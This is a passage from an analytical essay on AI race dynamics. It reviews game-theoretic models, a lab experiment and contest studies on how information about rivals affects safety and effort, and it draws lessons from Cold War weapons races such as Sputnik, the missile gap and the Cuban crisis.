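In a race without luck, bitter rivals with *e* = 1 and μ = 2 otherwise keep full safety. If both sides' safety matters equally, their safety level is only 0.5, and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 50%. The same factor applies to equally strong competitors whose capabilities are public. At *e* = 0.9 and *m* = 6, their safety level falls from 0.37 to 0.20.

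This happens for the same reason as pollution. A competitor that takes precautions bears all of the lost speed itself. But part of the benefit now comes when its rival wins, and a bitter enemy hardly cares whether its rival's technology works. Each side therefore leaves more of the precautions to the other.

A second, opposing effect applies to weak competitors. In the original model, a competitor that is likely to lose can be reckless, because its safety level matters only if it wins. Once the loser's safety level also matters, a weak competitor has some reason to be careful unless enmity is total, and moderately strong competitors may become the most dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is larger. In their simulations, at *m* = 5 and *m* = 10, the risk rises in all three information cases as the loser's share grows from zero to a half. Their figures for the private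 case use the same approach as the mistaken formula, so the results for the other two cases are more reliable.

They conclude that if only the winner can cause a disaster, policymakers should worry about weak competitors who gamble. If losers can cause one too, policymakers should pay more attention to strong competitors, for instance by sharing safety knowledge with the leader so that it sacrifices less by being cautious. Which situation applies to AI depends partly on whether progress is sudden or gradual. Emery and colleagues suggest that γ would be close to 1 if one developer suddenly found an algorithm that took it far beyond the rest, as long as it could copy a safe implementation. If capabilities grow gradually, those behind will also have powerful systems by the end, and their safety practices will matter nearly as much as the winner's.

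Disclosing safety practices would be more valuable in that second situation, because each competitor is exposed to what the other does even if it wins. The model can't show how much more valuable, since both sides can work out each other's safety levels from the equilibrium without disclosure.

### What would have to be measured

An observer would need to know enmity, decisiveness and the gap to place a real race in this model, and benchmarks don't measure any of them.

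Enmity (*e*) is the largest chance of disaster that a competitor would accept to win, if the alternative were losing to a rival whose technology was certain to be safe. A company that would accept a 5% chance of disaster to avoid coming second has an enmity of 0.05. Because the scale runs from victory to disaster, enmity depends on how bad a competitor thinks the disaster would be as well as on how much it dislikes its rival. If victory is worth 1, a rival's safe success is worth 0 and a disaster is worth −3, then *e* is only 0.25. Two governments could be bitter enemies and still have low enmity in this sense if both thought a disaster would be much worse than losing.

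*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats the cost of a disaster as a separate quantity and finds that it matters most. In their model, two states choose between pausing development of superintelligence, which is fully safe, and racing, which carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. When the states are nearly level and the perceived cost is low, the only stable outcome is that both race. If the cost is high enough, both prefer to pause. Between these extremes, some races are ones in which each state would pause if it trusted the other to, and in some lopsided races the leader pauses while the weaker state tries to overtake it. Moderate uncertainty about the path to superintelligence widens the range in which pausing is rational, much as a low *m* does.

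Decisiveness is harder to measure, as Emery-Xu and colleagues admit. They suggest looking at how confident competitors sound about the technology. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could have known how much a little extra effort would help. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long a bomb would take.

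Emery and colleagues distinguish two possibilities for AI. If developers can reach transformative AI by applying known methods with more computing power, the developer with more resources should reliably win, and *m* is high. If success depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, *m* is low. There is evidence for both. Developers can forecast some gains from additional computing power, but some recent progress has come from better algorithms, which are harder to predict. Polling researchers would not settle the value of *m* either, because they would have to estimate how likely a small lead is to win the whole race, and nobody has seen such a race finish.

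Competitors' beliefs about decisiveness may matter more than the truth, since those beliefs guide their choices. A developer that publishes a smooth curve of improvement with computing power may reveal its own position, but it also gives rivals a reason to think that effort produces predictable gains. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid and certain progress can raise the risk even if it is unfounded. They also point out that a competitor might cut corners merely because it thinks its rival believes the race is decisive. The model omits this effect because it assumes that both sides know *m* and agree on it.

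The gap is a developer's lead relative to the time full precautions would take. A three-month lead is a gap of 0.5 if full precautions would take six months, but only 0.125 if they would take two years. A ranking of models by test score shows which developer is ahead, but not whether the lead is long enough for careful testing. To judge that, an observer would also need to estimate how fast the developers are improving and how much time their precautions take. As safety work becomes slower or more expensive, the same lead in months becomes a smaller gap and the race gets closer, even if neither developer's position changes.

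Gaps also change over time, although this model holds them fixed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, when restraint holds, the follower develops at full speed until it catches up, while the leader may pause to let safety research advance. A wide gap may allow caution, but only until the follower closes it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues noted that leading AI laboratories published results about their capabilities and still invested heavily in safety research, which the 2013 model does not predict for close rivals. They attributed this to uncertainty about the path of development. Low enmity or a gap wider than it looked from outside would produce the same behaviour, so the observation can't establish which of the three was responsible. The researchers also cautioned against relying too much on any single model, including their own.

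## How competitors behave when they learn who is ahead

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, and in the version with luck, competitors choose a safety level once and wait for the result. Real developers learn about each other as the race goes on and can change course in response. Economists have studied this situation in contests for prizes, promotions and patents, where an organiser decides whether to tell contestants how their rivals are doing. Organisers usually want contestants to work as hard as possible, so they would regret news that makes a laggard give up. Someone who fears an AI race may want developers to try less hard, and could welcome such news.

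### News that discourages and news that encourages

In a simple model, two contestants work for two periods, the higher total wins, and the organiser may announce the gap halfway. Extra effort is most likely to change the outcome when the gap is small, so announcing a small gap makes both contestants work harder, and announcing a large one makes both work less. According to *Dynamic Tournament Design* (Lemus and Marshall, 2020), Aoyagi compared full disclosure with no disclosure in such a tournament in 2010, and Ederer added private information the same year.

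The effect of announcing the gap on total effort depends on how quickly effort becomes more expensive. Suppose an extra unit of effort is worth 10 to each contestant in a close race and 2 in a lopsided one, and that both are equally likely. Contestants who don't know the gap value the extra unit at 6. If the cost of the next unit equals the effort already made, contestants stop at 10 or 2 units after an announcement and at 6 without one, so average effort is the same. If that cost equals the square of the effort already made, the announcement slightly lowers average effort, from 2.45 to 2.29. If it equals the square root, the announcement raises average effort from 36 to 52. *Optimal Effort Incentives in Dynamic Tournaments* likewise finds that the organiser's choice of whether to announce depends only on the cost of effort.

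In all these cases, the announcement makes close races more intense and lopsided races less intense. For a dangerous technology, this pattern may matter more than the announcement's average effect, because close races already have the least safety in the one-shot models.

A large lead may not make the leader relax. *Designing Dynamic Contests*, by Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, describes two older models that differ on this point. In Harris and Vickers's 1987 model, the leader works harder as the gap narrows. In Hörner's 2004 model, firms invest most when they are far ahead, to make the lead last, or well behind, to stop the rival from pulling further ahead.

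Bimpikis and colleagues' own model adds doubt about whether the goal is attainable. Two contestants must complete two stages, and the first may turn out to be impossible. News that one of them has completed it discourages the other, who is now behind, but also encourages it by proving that the stage is possible. Let λ be the rate at which a contestant completes the first stage if it is possible, μ the rate for the second stage, *c* the yearly cost of working and *r* the discount rate. Once the leader has completed the first stage, the laggard continues only if the prize *R* is large enough:

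*R* ≥ (*c*/μ)(1 + (2μ + *r*)/λ).

Suppose that the first stage takes a year on average and the second takes two, that work costs $1 billion a year, and that the discount rate is 10%. The leader then continues if the prize is above $2 billion, while the laggard continues only if it is above $4.2 billion. If the first stage takes four years, the laggard's threshold rises to $10.8 billion. Learning that it is behind therefore makes the laggard quit only when the prize is modest compared with the cost of catching up. Developers who expect advanced AI to be worth trillions of dollars may keep going even when they know they are well behind.

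A lack of progress is also informative. Suppose a contestant starts 50% confident that the first stage is possible. After a year without success, its confidence falls to 27%. If it can see that its rival has also failed, its confidence falls to 12%, and it may quit sooner. *Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation* (Deck and Kimbrough, 2016) tested a related model in the laboratory. Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2022) explain in *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition* that hiding results led to better innovation outcomes in that experiment, because news of rivals' failures could only discourage contestants.

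Disclosing failures could slow a race, while disclosing a breakthrough could speed it up and attract outsiders who had thought the goal impossible. But publishing only failures would not work for long, because rivals would start to take silence as a sign of success.

### When a laggard gives up and when it gambles

A follower can change its methods as well as its effort. In Liu's *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), competitors can make steady progress or take a risky option that might move them forward quickly. The follower drops out if the leader gets far enough ahead. Before that point, it takes the risky option, however low the return. If the return is moderate, the leader sometimes takes the risky option too.

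These gambles put only the competitors' own progress at risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) adds the possibility of a shared disaster. In its model, two states gain technical knowledge over time, partly by chance. In each period, a state can wait, build a modest, well-understood version of the technology, or build a more powerful one. The powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

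Whether a close race is safer than an unequal one depends on the enmity between competitors and on how far behind the laggard is. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard has little chance of winning even by cutting corners on safety, the risk is lower while it stays behind. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, the risk falls when it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare competing states to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level can win without cheating and those far behind give up, but those in between can win only by cheating.

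In the 2013 model, by contrast, equal rivals whose capabilities are public take no safety precautions. In Stafford and colleagues' model, states can wait for safer technology, and a state that is level with its rival still has a good chance of winning if it waits. Their results suggest that a bitter rival may be most dangerous when it learns that it is moderately far behind. The effect of learning this is an inference, because the paper varies the size of the gap but not what the states know about it.

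The same model suggests that sharing safety research can raise the total risk, because states may respond to a somewhat safer technology by deploying more dangerous versions of it. This response is less likely between bitter enemies, and safety research is then more likely to reduce the risk.

Dropping out of the race also does little to protect a company from a disaster that someone else causes. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. In their model, firms in a market above a critical size race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them.

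Suppose that success is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the loser, and that each firm's AGI has a 20% chance of causing a disaster in which both firms lose 5. Winning is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, so a firm would rather that nobody built AGI. But if its rival wins, its expected payoff is −1, so it would rather win than let its rival win. Learning that AGI is dangerous, or that its rival is ahead, may therefore not persuade the firm to leave the race. A credible promise by its rival to slow down might influence it more. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the researchers work, when a firm in the model credibly commits to slower, safer development, its competitors slow down too.

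### Agreements that need a gap of the right size

A leader could also try to persuade a laggard to stop racing. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary draft, studies a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares its other discoveries. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology under an arrangement in which most of them forgo nuclear weapons.

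Paying the laggard to stop racing would be less reliable than sharing knowledge with it. If the leader paid in instalments, it would stop paying once it was so far ahead that the laggard could no longer resume the race. If it paid everything at once, the laggard could take the money and keep racing. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep the agreement.

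When winning is very valuable and smaller advances in AI also bring large benefits, the pact works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small. This is because a leader that is very far ahead has little reason to share anything, and a laggard that is almost level presumably has too good a chance of winning to drop out. If the smaller advances bring little benefit, however, the leader can persuade even a distant laggard not to compete.

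To agree on a pact, the leader and the laggard need at least a rough idea of the gap between them. A leader that underestimates its rival may not offer a pact, and a laggard that overestimates its own chances may refuse one. An outside evaluator who measured both could correct such mistakes, as in Fearon's argument about war. But the measurement could also end a pact by revealing that the leader no longer needed it. Stafford and Trager find that a pact can survive imperfect monitoring of compliance. They leave open how to measure research progress, though they suggest the leader could hand over everything it had discovered before a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule.

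### An experiment with safe and unsafe development

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people choose between safe and unsafe development in a race. They recruited participants online and put them in pairs, with each person representing a company. In every round, both participants chose either safe development, which moved them forward by 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them by 1.5. Unsafe development also earned more points in that round. If both played safe, each earned 1 point, and if both played unsafe, each earned 2. If only one played unsafe, that participant earned 2.4 and the other 0.6.

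From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the race ended, the participant who had moved furthest won 100 points (£2), or the two split the prize if they were level. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback rose in proportion to the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, reaching 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, if every move was unsafe. One participant's setback did not harm the other.

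The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance. They expected participants to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among gambles, to predict unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. Participants played unsafe about 56% of the time at both risk levels.

This may be partly because the prize makes even a tiny lead worth so much that the danger hardly matters, as in the 2013 model. In a nine-round race, two participants who always play safe each earn 59 points. If one of them plays unsafe once, that participant wins the whole prize, with only a 10% chance of a setback even when the maximum risk is 90%. The participant's expected earnings rise to 99 points, compared with 103 if the maximum is 60%.

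Participants played unsafe more often, 64% of the time, when the maximum was 10%. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite result, but the summary statistics support this one.) The researchers added this group after seeing the first results, and it contained a much larger share of South Africans than the 60% group. The difference in unsafe play is not statistically significant in regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics.

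The paper's main findings come from exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Participants were more likely to play unsafe after their rival had done so. In the fullest regression, for participants who had just played safe themselves, the odds of playing unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if their rival had just played unsafe (coefficient 0.607). A different regression, planned in advance, gives each pair its own baseline and puts the figure at only 1.3 times, just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). Part of the stronger association may therefore reflect habits that pairs had settled into.

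The evidence about falling behind is weaker. The fullest regression implies that the effect of being ahead depended on what had happened in the previous round:

| Previous round | Change in odds of unsafe play for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both played safe | −26% |
| Participant safe, rival unsafe | −8% |
| Participant unsafe, rival safe | +19% |
| Both played unsafe | +23% |

The researchers report that players who were ahead played unsafe significantly less often only after rounds in which both players had played safe, and that result is not significant if the regression leaves out first-round choices. Simpler regressions without these distinctions show no reduction.

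Participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment could always see their rival's last move, earnings, accumulated risk and progress, so the results are only indirect evidence about transparency. If people do copy their rivals, seeing a rival's choices could spread caution as well as recklessness. The researchers interpreted the results with a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. In that model, the best strategy is to start safe and then copy the rival's previous move when the maximum risk is 90%, and to start unsafe and then copy when it is 60%. Both strategies depend on seeing what the rival has done about safety, which a capability score would not reveal.

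### Experiments that changed what contestants could see

Other researchers have varied the information that contestants receive, but they measured effort and did not give contestants a choice about safety. Their results are evidence about whether disclosure makes competitors hurry, but they provide little evidence about whether it makes them cut corners.

Lemus and Marshall ran 44 contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to make accurate predictions from data. They invited five students to each and offered a $50 prize. They gave a randomly chosen half of the contests a live public leaderboard. These contests averaged about 39 submissions over ten days, compared with about 8 for the others, and their best entries were more accurate. However, students in the contests without a leaderboard also got no feedback on their own work, which may explain some of the difference.

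Lemus and Marshall also used data from 57 large Kaggle contests to build a model in which contestants always see their own scores. In the model, hiding the leaderboard reduces submissions by 21% on average, and the reduction comes from stronger contestants.

In a laboratory experiment by Hudja and colleagues, by contrast, competitors made less effort when they could see the best score so far. The experiment had 96 students compete in pairs over ten periods. In each period a student could pay $1 for a random score, and the highest score at the end won $10. The pairs bought an average of 8.50 scores when students saw only their own results and 7.54 when they also saw the best score so far. Leaders mostly stopped buying, but followers were more persistent than the theory predicted. In the last period, when the best score was above 15, followers bought another score 39% of the time, compared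 with a predicted 21%.

Performance feedback can reduce competitors' effort without reducing progress. *Performance feedback in competitive product development*, a study of contests between designers, finds that feedback weakens incentives but still increases the number of high-quality designs.

*Procuring New Ideas* (Bossard, Möller and Roux, 2026) offers a possible explanation for the conflicting results on effort. In its model, two contestants each have an idea and can pay for a second one, and the best idea wins. If a second idea costs less than about 17% of the prize, total investment is highest when contestants know nothing about each other. Between 17% and 40%, it is highest when they know only who is ahead, and above 40%, when they know each other's exact scores. When ideas are cheap, most contestants would buy a second one anyway, so information mainly leads some of them not to.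 When ideas are expensive, followers mainly learn when the leader is weak enough to beat. This is consistent with Hudja and colleagues' experiment, in which each attempt cost 10% of the prize and the leaderboard reduced effort.

Bossard and colleagues tested the model with 324 students, divided equally among the three kinds of information. Students who knew only who was ahead did not differ significantly in overall investment from those who knew nothing about their rival. When the prize was twice the cost of an idea, students who saw exact scores invested about 7 percentage points more often than those who knew only the ranking. At higher prizes, this difference was not statistically significant.

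The size of the gap between the two ideas' scores also affected whether students invested, although under the model it should not have. A second idea was a fresh random draw, so only the leading score determined whether it was worth buying. But for a given leading score, each extra point in the gap lowered the odds of investing by about 8% for leaders and 11% for followers.

Seeing exact scores also made leaders less willing to settle for the idea they had. When the prize was smallest, leaders who knew only that they were ahead stopped investing, on average, once their idea scored above 1.8 out of 10, but those who also saw their rival's score stopped at 3.3. If developers respond the same way, one that knows only that it is ahead may slow down, while one that knows its rival is just behind may keep racing.

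## What past weapons races show about revealing and hiding

The contestants in these experiments saw accurate scores, but governments in twentieth-century weapons races had to rely on speeches, parades, test launches and spies, and their rivals had staged much of what they saw. Emery-Xu and colleagues, who use several of these races to illustrate their model, suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented the missile race of the late 1950s by proving how few missiles it had. The historical evidence for this is weak. The United States learned the truth in 1961 but kept building missiles. It also announced what it knew, which may have contributed to the Soviet decision to put missiles in Cuba.

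### The German bomb

Einstein's later regret suggests that with better information about Germany, he wouldn't have supported the American bomb project, but it doesn't show that the project would have stopped. (Emery-Xu and colleagues present his expression of regret as a letter to President Roosevelt, who had died two years before Newsweek printed it.)

Later events suggest that it might not have. Emery-Xu and colleagues, citing the former nuclear war planner Daniel Ellsberg, note that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose. By 1944 the project was consuming 0.4% of American GDP. The first test explosion, which Edward Teller had feared might ignite the atmosphere, took place two months after Germany surrendered, although Japan was still fighting.

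Secrecy also kept information from some observers but not others. American physicists began to conceal their results around 1940, but Soviet spies still learned enough to speed up their country's bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the spying saved a year or two.

### Sputnik and the missile gap

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. President Eisenhower had not treated speed as a priority for the American satellite programme, but he now did. After a failed attempt in December, the United States launched its own satellite four months after Sputnik. Bird and Bird add in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of essays and declassified documents from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), that Washington started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. Two of the most important,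 the Minuteman land-based missile and the Polaris submarine missile, were already under way, as Morgan (2023) points out, and received more money.

This is good evidence that a visible achievement can make a rival hurry, but surprise may explain part of the reaction. According to *Starting to Crack a Hard Target* (David, 2020), American intelligence had missed practically every important Soviet breakthrough of the period. A government that had watched the satellite being built might have reacted sooner and with less alarm.

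Sputnik also made Soviet claims about missiles easier to believe, since a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can carry a warhead to another continent. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, said his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". But its first such missile was unwieldy, needed a huge launch site and used fuel that could not stay in the rocket for long, so the Soviets deployed very few.

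An American intelligence estimate of February 1960 predicted how many would be ready to launch. The Air Force disagreed with the later figures and gave its own. Bird and Bird's collection compares both forecasts with the actual numbers:

| Date | Actual launchers | Intelligence agencies' forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
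| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

Khrushchev's boasts were only one reason for the error. In a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, the journalist Fred Kaplan traces an even higher forecast, of 500 missiles by the end of 1962, to an earlier scare about Soviet bombers. American analysts had calculated that the Soviets would need about 500 bombers to destroy the important targets in the United States and assumed they would build them. When the bombers did not appear, Air Force intelligence reused the number for missiles.

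Some Americans also had reasons to prefer a high estimate. A large Soviet missile force would justify a large American one, and the Air Force would get much of the money. In June 1961 the Air Force estimated that the Soviets had at least 120 missiles deployed, while the Army and Navy, working from the same scarce evidence, put the number at "a few". But self-interest doesn't fully explain the high estimates, because CIA analysts, who had no missile budget to defend, had also accepted the forecast of 500.

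Three sources of intelligence ended the dispute. The U-2 spy plane had photographed test sites but not most of the areas where missiles might be. In August 1960 the first successful Corona satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights together. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported in spring 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax. By September, after further satellite coverage, the official estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 launchers. The figure of four comes from later analysis.

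### Why the build-up continued

Roswell Gilpatric, deputy secretary of defense under President Kennedy, told WGBH that he and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had realised by February or March 1961 that the missile gap favoured the United States. Kahan and Long (1972), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, describe the administration as less sure and unable to rule out large-scale Soviet production. Kennedy's first defence plan tripled the rate of building Polaris submarines and doubled the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles.

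The plan stayed in place after the September estimate. McNamara later called it a "hedge" in case the Soviets used their factories to build a large force quickly. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles.

The hedge made some sense, because accurate information about a rival's current strength did not show how strong it would soon be. Penkovskiy, who had exposed the hoax, also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles, and its force did grow from 4 launchers in mid-1961 to 91 two years later.

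The Air Force was also competing with the Navy. In another interview, the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986*, Gilpatric recalled that the Air Force first wanted several thousand Minutemen and then asked for 2,000, partly because the Navy's Polaris programme had got ahead. After months of argument, he and McNamara recommended 1,000. Without better information about the Soviets, the Air Force could have kept citing a huge Soviet force, and the build-up might have been larger still. But that information did nothing to settle the contest between the two American services.

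Emery-Xu and colleagues think the race might have been avoided if Khrushchev had proved early on how weak he was, but proof would have shown American planners how few missiles they had to destroy. The American Prospect's *Did the U.S. Military Plan a Nuclear First Strike for 1963?* (1994) reports that the American military had been preparing plans for a pre-emptive strike since 1957. Senior officers and intelligence officials presented an assessment of the plans to Kennedy in July 1961, when some of them apparently believed that the American lead might make a successful first strike possible in late 1963. Khrushchev therefore had a strong reason to hide the true number of missiles, apart from the concessions he hoped to win by inflating it. The model cannot account for this reason because its competitors cannot attack each other.

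### The speech that exposed Soviet weakness

Gilpatric publicly ended the bluff on 21 October 1961, in a speech to business leaders at Hot Springs, Virginia. According to the excerpts in Time's *Our Real Strength*, he said that the United States had 600 heavy bombers and tens of thousands of vehicles for delivering nuclear weapons. He said that even after a surprise attack, it could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviets could use in a first strike. According to Realtime1960s' *Kennedy spokesman*, he also said that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to take the Kremlin's boasts at face value.

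Kennedy had read the speech in advance. In the 1986 interview, Gilpatric said it was aimed at both the Soviet government, which had been threatening Western access to Berlin, and the NATO allies, whom Washington wanted to spend more on conventional forces.

The administration had a serious argument that the speech would make war less likely. Kahan and Long quote Roger Hilsman, then head of intelligence at the State Department, as saying that if Khrushchev went on assuming that the Americans believed in the missile gap, he "would very probably bring the world dangerously close to war". A leader who thinks his bluff is working will push harder than one who knows it has failed. Khrushchev announced that he was dropping his deadline for a German peace treaty on 17 October, before Gilpatric spoke, so the speech did not prompt that announcement.

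Soviet leaders already knew how few missiles they had. Now they had public confirmation that the Americans knew too. Their allies, their Chinese rivals and the governments they had been trying to impress had the same confirmation. According to Kahan and Long, Soviet leaders also realised that the United States could locate their missiles as well as count them. The Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, accused the Americans of "preparing a surprise nuclear attack".

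A year later, the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. The CIA's *The Soviet Missile Base Venture in Cuba* (1964), an internal reconstruction of Soviet thinking, gives some support to the view that exposing the American nuclear advantage helped lead Moscow to deploy them. It says that by the autumn of 1961 Moscow could see that American leaders knew of their advantage and intended to publicise and increase it. A Soviet source whom the CIA considered reliable reported that by mid-January 1962 Khrushchev had decided to do his best to correct the imbalance within the year.

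Putting missiles in Cuba was the quickest way for the Soviets to improve the strategic balance. They had plenty of shorter-range missiles that could reach most American cities from the island. About 40 launchers there would have increased the number of strategic missiles they could fire at the United States by more than half. They almost certainly could not have built 40 more intercontinental missiles by that autumn at any price. Kahan and Long likewise conclude that improving the balance was Khrushchev's main motive and say most other analysts agreed.

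But that motive depended mainly on the American lead, which would have existed without the speech. Khrushchev had other reasons too. The CIA's source said frustration over Germany and Berlin mattered most in his decision to correct the imbalance. Khrushchev himself said he wanted to protect Cuba from invasion, a plausible concern after the failed American-backed landing at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961. *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis* (Schwarz, 2013) emphasises the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey, on the Soviet border, which the historian Sheldon Stern calls "a key reason" for the decision. Kennedy also said in March 1962 that the United States might in some circumstances use nuclear weapons first, and according to the CIA study, this had worried Khrushchev a great deal.

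The speech therefore probably contributed to the crisis by adding urgency to a problem Khrushchev already had. Its effect is hard to isolate because the Americans were extending their lead at the same time as they were announcing it. According to Publishers Weekly's review, *We All Lost the Cold War*, by the political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, concludes more broadly that American deterrence in 1962 provoked more than it restrained.

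The public disclosure alarmed Khrushchev and humiliated him in front of his allies. Telling him privately that his bluff had failed might have avoided the humiliation, but it would not have reassured NATO. Gilpatric recalled that being able to use the figures in public made his talks with British, Italian and West German ministers easier.

The Soviets then tried to hide the missiles in Cuba. According to the CIA study, Khrushchev would probably have preferred to keep them secret until they were ready, but he apparently judged that his men could not conceal the larger sites from American aircraft. Soviet officials issued misleading statements and eventually lied outright. Hiding the missiles delayed the confrontation, but Kahan and Long argue that the deceit, together with the defiance of Kennedy's warnings, did as much as the missiles' military value to provoke a strong American response.

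### Four cases in a table

Emery-Xu and colleagues sort four episodes by whether capabilities were public and how far the laggard was behind a capable leader. The entries show how much risk they think the laggard took.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Private capabilities** | Low: South Africa's bomb | High: the missile race |
| **Public capabilities** | High: the space race | Low: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

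The pattern matches their model, in which seeing the gap calms rivals when it is wide and provokes them when it is narrow. But the researchers picked one case for each cell to illustrate these predictions, so the table can't test them. A test would need races chosen without regard to how they turned out.

The missile race fits the model badly. Khrushchev wanted the United States to conclude that it was far behind and give up, as a competitor in the model does when everyone can see that it is far behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues say the strategy backfired because he never backed up his claims. But American analysts largely believed him, and a CIA paper of June 1959 accepted as fact that mass production had begun. The United States thought it was falling far behind, but it sped up instead of giving up. The model also assumes that competitors don't lie to each other, and lies were central to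 this case.

Sputnik and the missile race also overlap too much to serve as separate examples. The rocket used for the first Soviet intercontinental missile also launched Soviet satellites, and the American response to Sputnik included money for missiles. Emery-Xu and colleagues classify Sputnik as a public capability with a small gap and the missile force as a private one with a large gap, but Americans in 1957 were reacting to both.

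South Africa is an odd example of a small gap. From 1971 it pursued what the political scientist Vipin Narang calls a "hidden" strategy, which put secrecy ahead of speed. It completed its first bomb in 1979, had built five more by 1990, and then dismantled them all. Emery-Xu and colleagues call the first bomb "thermonuclear", but South Africa's weapons were simpler fission devices. The paper compares South Africa with the United States and the Soviet Union, which each had thousands of more advanced weapons.

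The paper argues that secrecy kept South Africa's rivals from racing and the rest of the world from reacting strongly. Secrecy may have helped, but it was incomplete, because the United States was suspicious enough to stop exporting nuclear fuel to the country. A race would also have needed a rival that was able and willing to build a bomb in response, and the paper doesn't identify one.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has the opposite problem, because it does much more than publish the size of the gap. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that countries that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear technology, while those that pursue them risk punishment, so knowledge of the gap can't fully explain restraint. They cite Argentina and Brazil as countries that could have built weapons but chose not to. But those two were closer in capability to each other than to any nuclear power,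 so if each saw the other as its main rival, they are an example of a small gap. North Korea did build weapons despite a wide and public gap, which they attribute to high enmity.

The outcomes in the table also differ from the model's outcome, which is how much safety a competitor gives up. In the missile race, the outcome is the number of weapons. In the space race it is mainly speed, and in the other two cases it is whether countries built or spread nuclear weapons at all. These cases may still show that information affects competition, but they provide little evidence about whether information makes technology less safe.

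### Why states show or hide

In most race models, someone outside the race decides what competitors can see, but historically competitors usually tried to decide this themselves. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise two models of states that can arm secretly before they bargain. In Andrew Kydd's 2000 model, states that others consider weak tend to arm in private to get better terms. Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori found in 2008 that states prefer to keep their capabilities private for the same reason, even if this makes war more likely.

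A small example shows how secrecy could lead to war. Suppose a state would get 30 from a war without new weapons and 50 with them, and the weapons cost 10. If its rival assumes it has bought them and concedes 50 to avoid a war, the state would do better not to buy them. But if the rival assumes it hasn't and offers only 30, the state would do better to buy the weapons and fight, which leaves it with 40. The rival can't safely assume either, so it has to guess, and it may offer too little to a state that has armed, which would then fight. An inspector could remove this danger, but the state would lose its chance to win concessions for weapons it never bought.

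If a state already has a secret weapon, showing it may impress rivals and allies, but it also gives the enemy time to find an answer. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, find that states are more likely to show a capability when it could be duplicated, so that losing it would presumably matter less, or when the enemy may not be able to counter it. They apply the theory to American efforts to hunt Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, writes that as Western detection improved and Soviet submarines' missiles gained range, the submarines withdrew to waters near home, where Soviet ships and aircraft could protect them.

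Holmes objects that the choice is rarely all or nothing. A navy can reveal that it can hit ships at a certain distance while keeping the missile's details secret, much as an AI company can announce what a model does without explaining how it built it. He adds that a completely secret weapon may work badly in war because its crew has never practised with it in realistic conditions. *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), an exchange between Green and Long and two critics, discusses another risk of disclosure, that the technology will spread.

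Too much secrecy can also tempt an enemy to attack. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken warns that a rival unaware of America's classified weapons may overestimate its own chances and start a war. This is Fearon's argument about hidden strength, but Mahnken recommends choosing what to reveal, when and how, whether to deter a rival, confuse it or make it waste money. One of his cases is the B-2 stealth bomber.

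A rival can't safely treat a display as a sign of strength. In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu identify three reasons a state may reveal a secret capability during a crisis: to substitute for military action, to lower the risk in a standoff, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield. Khrushchev advertised missiles he didn't have and Gilpatric advertised a real US lead, both to influence what happened in Berlin.

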